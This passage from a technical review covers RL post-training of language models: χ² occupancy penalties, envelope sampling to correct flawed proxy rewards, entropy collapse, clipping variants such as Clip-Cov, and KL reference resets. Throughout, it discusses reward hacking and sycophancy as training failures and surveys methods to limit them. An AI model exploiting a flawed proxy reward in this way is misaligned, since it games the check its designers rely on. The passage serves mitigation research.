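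The paper instead penalises changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. It also replaces KL with the χ² divergence, the average of π/π_base − 1 under the new policy, where π and π_base are the occupancy measures of the new and base policies. If a state-action pair becomes 100 times as common, it contributes 99 to that average but only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the KL divergence. χ² is therefore much harsher than KL on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

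This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each improvement in standard deviations of that reward. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With r = 0.6, a proxy improvement of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.33. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound is −1, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

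The experiments used five environments, with five seeds per setting. The table shows the median true reward at the best penalty strength, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
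| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every run without a penalty ended far below the base policy. The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented that, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the policy ended up only about as good as the base policy. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in all five tasks. The paper's claim that occupancy penalties "consistently" do better than action penalties is too strong, because in traffic control the state-only version scored −2.18, worse than the KL penalty on actions. The experimenters used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, as a designer could do with held-out accuracy.

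For a chat model that writes a single response, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy, so the last row compares only χ² with KL, and the difference is small. *Correlated Proxies* predicts that action and occupancy penalties will differ for agents that use tools. They may differ less for a search agent than in the simulators, because the agent's state is its whole transcript, and summing the KL over all its tokens already gives the divergence between distributions of complete rollouts. For such an agent, switching to χ² may matter more than switching to occupancy.

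### Correcting the reward before training on it

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) presents envelope sampling, a method for choosing which outputs experts should label so that a designer can correct the proxy before the final training run. The method does not replace the KL penalty, and its theory assumes that training reaches the KL-regularised optimum.

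Labelling ordinary outputs rarely reveals the rare ones that the proxy scores too highly. Envelope sampling instead samples from a model already trained on the flawed proxy, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs. In the paper's simplified theoretical case, suppose 100 kinds of bad output together make up 1% of what the starting model writes. About 1,500 labels on envelope samples would uncover all of them with 95% probability. With 7,000 labels on ordinary samples, strong enough training would still probably make bad outputs at least ten times as common as before.

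In experiments on clinical note writing and sycophancy, recalibrating the proxy reduced reward hacking with envelope samples but not with ordinary ones. A program can check a search agent's answers, so labels are easy to get, and the useful part of the idea is to look for flaws in a bonus among rollouts from a policy that has already trained on it.

### Why entropy falls

Suppose an agent picks one query 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.33. Entropy falls to 0.20 if training reinforces the common query until it reaches 95%, but rises to 0.50 if training reinforces the rare query until it reaches 20%.

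*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the change in entropy is driven by the covariance between an action's probability and the change in its logit, which under policy-gradient training is proportional to the action's advantage. This covariance stayed mostly positive throughout the paper's training runs, so training mainly reinforced choices the policy already favoured and entropy kept falling.

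Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b are constants. At zero entropy, performance reaches a ceiling of b − a. For small H, e^H is close to 1 + H, so the curve implies that performance rises roughly in proportion to the entropy lost, much as the two percentages suggest.

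If a run has only a limited amount of entropy to lose, a shaping reward could use up some of it on formatting or a fixed search pattern without raising accuracy. Accuracy would then level off below the curve. This is a plausible way for a shaping reward to cause a plateau, but the fit doesn't test it.

The fit also doesn't show that low entropy causes the ceiling. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which models improved when trained to minimise entropy. Some of the early fall in entropy is clearly useful. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy at first fell fastest in a mathematics model's wrong answers, as the model stopped writing irrelevant text, mixing languages and breaking the answer format.

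### Wider clipping and control of single tokens

PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its new probability exceeds 1 + ε times the old one, usually with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 in one round of updates, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, raises ε only for increases, typically to 0.28. If a good token rose by the maximum every time, it would get from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22. DAPO leaves the limit on decreases unchanged because loosening it would let training push token probabilities down to zero. In DAPO's experiments, the change kept entropy higher and produced more varied samples.

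*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower and upper clipping limits affect entropy even when the rewards are random. A change in entropy may therefore be unrelated to learning the task.

DAPO also discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, as *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes. When there is a shaping reward, this filtering may matter more than the clipping, because it removes groups of answers whose rewards differ only because of the shaping reward. A similar filter largely prevented the collapse of Wang's household agents.

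Cui and colleagues target the tokens that lower entropy most. For each token, they multiply how far its log-probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. Clip-Cov blocks the update for a small number of tokens with high products, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. Verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, gives scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. Their plain averages are:

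| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| Wider upper clipping | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

The page gives slightly different averages, with KL-Cov ahead at both sizes. It also reports improvements on every benchmark, but Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC at both sizes. The gains are still substantial for the larger model.

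A much longer comparison, in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), is less encouraging. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the collapse, most updates contained neither a difference in reward nor any token that Clip-Cov acted on, so training did not reverse the decline. The methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. GTPO, for example, drove entropy almost to zero early on and still finished at 71.0%.

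### A bonus only during the plateau

Deng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics with GRPO, wider upper clipping and no KL penalty. At step 200, after accuracy had levelled off, they began increasing the size of the advantages for tokens late in each response, and stopped after 100 steps. This method weights tokens by position rather than entropy, though it also raised entropy. A second method, used throughout training, gave more weight to responses with low perplexity, meaning those to which the model assigned high probability.

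| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.23% | 51.64% |
| Position bonus during the plateau | 45.46% | 53.69% |
| Perplexity weighting throughout | 46.01% | 54.21% |

The paper's headline gains of 1.51 and 2.31 points are averages over the two methods. The plateau bonus alone added 1.23 and 2.05 points, less than the method that ran from the start did. It also lowered the score on one of the four benchmarks by more than a point for each model.

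The description of the bonus probably contains a misprint. The printed settings would give every token almost exactly the same bonus. Changing the sign of one constant would make the bonus switch on around the middle of the response, which fits its stated purpose. Either way, Deng and colleagues showed that a small change to the updates can still raise accuracy during a plateau. Their baseline already penalised overlong responses, but they did not test whether that penalty had caused the plateau.

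### Entropy explosion

The obvious remedy for falling entropy is to add a bonus c·H to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and c is a coefficient. This is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that picks all tokens equally often, because the entropy of a choice among V tokens equals ln V minus the KL divergence from that uniform policy. The bonus therefore pulls the policy towards random tokens, whereas an ordinary KL penalty pulls it back towards a model that writes fluent text.

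This makes the coefficient hard to set. Suppose the one right token out of 150,000 earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The best policy picks the right token 99.97% of the time at c = 0.05, but only 13% of the time at c = 0.1.

Verma added an entropy bonus to the next two versions of the search agent whose entropy had collapsed. When the bonus was small, entropy still collapsed, and when it was large, entropy exploded and the agent wrote incoherent text. Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. Two versions can't establish that, but entropy was sensitive enough to the bonus's size to make it believable that a constant bonus is hard to tune. An adaptive bonus, one of the methods compared in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy above a chosen threshold.

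Verma's fourth version used wider upper clipping, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth added Clip-Cov, and entropy settled at about 0.73 before drifting down to 0.64 by step 750. Verma considers this range healthy, but both values are more than three times the first version's starting entropy of 0.188, so the runs may not be directly comparable. Accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750, but both sets were very small. Verma also reports a later run in which Clip-Cov did not stop response length from collapsing.

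### Drop the KL term or move the reference?

DAPO leaves out the KL penalty. The usual argument is that a program checking final answers stays reliable however far the policy moves, so the penalty is unnecessary. Training can work without it, as in Deng and colleagues' GRPO baseline, which raised Qwen2.5-7B from 26.6% to 44.2%. But there was no matching run with a penalty, so this result doesn't show that removing it helps.

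Dropping the KL penalty also has risks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β is zero, the objective does not refer to the starting model, and the policy may forget other abilities. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns of drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. The argument for dropping the penalty also applies only to the outcome reward. A retrieval bonus may stop correlating with correct answers as the policy changes, even if the answer checker is always correct.

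The alternative is to keep the penalty and update the reference model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL term dominates the objective. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser. DeepSeek-R1 also replaces its reference model regularly.

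The formula for the optimum does not predict such a stall. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, always solving it requires a KL divergence of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.18, far less than the reward of 1. The stall presumably comes from changes that increase the divergence without increasing the reward, such as a drift in wording. A designer can test for it by training two copies of a checkpoint and resetting the reference model in one of them.

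*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly compares resetting the reference with weakening the KL penalty, though it uses a learned reward model instead of an answer checker. Resetting worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start. It also beat a schedule that lowered the penalty coefficient from β to β/i in round i, even though the two methods have the same optimum if every round converges. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved reliable.

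Resetting the reference policy also lets the effect of a misleading bonus build up. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(kR/β), where π_ref is the original reference. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour by e after one round and by e⁵, or about 148, after five. If held-out accuracy has already started to fall, resetting to the latest policy includes the damage in the new reference. It is safer to reset to the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy and to correct or remove the bonus before continuing.
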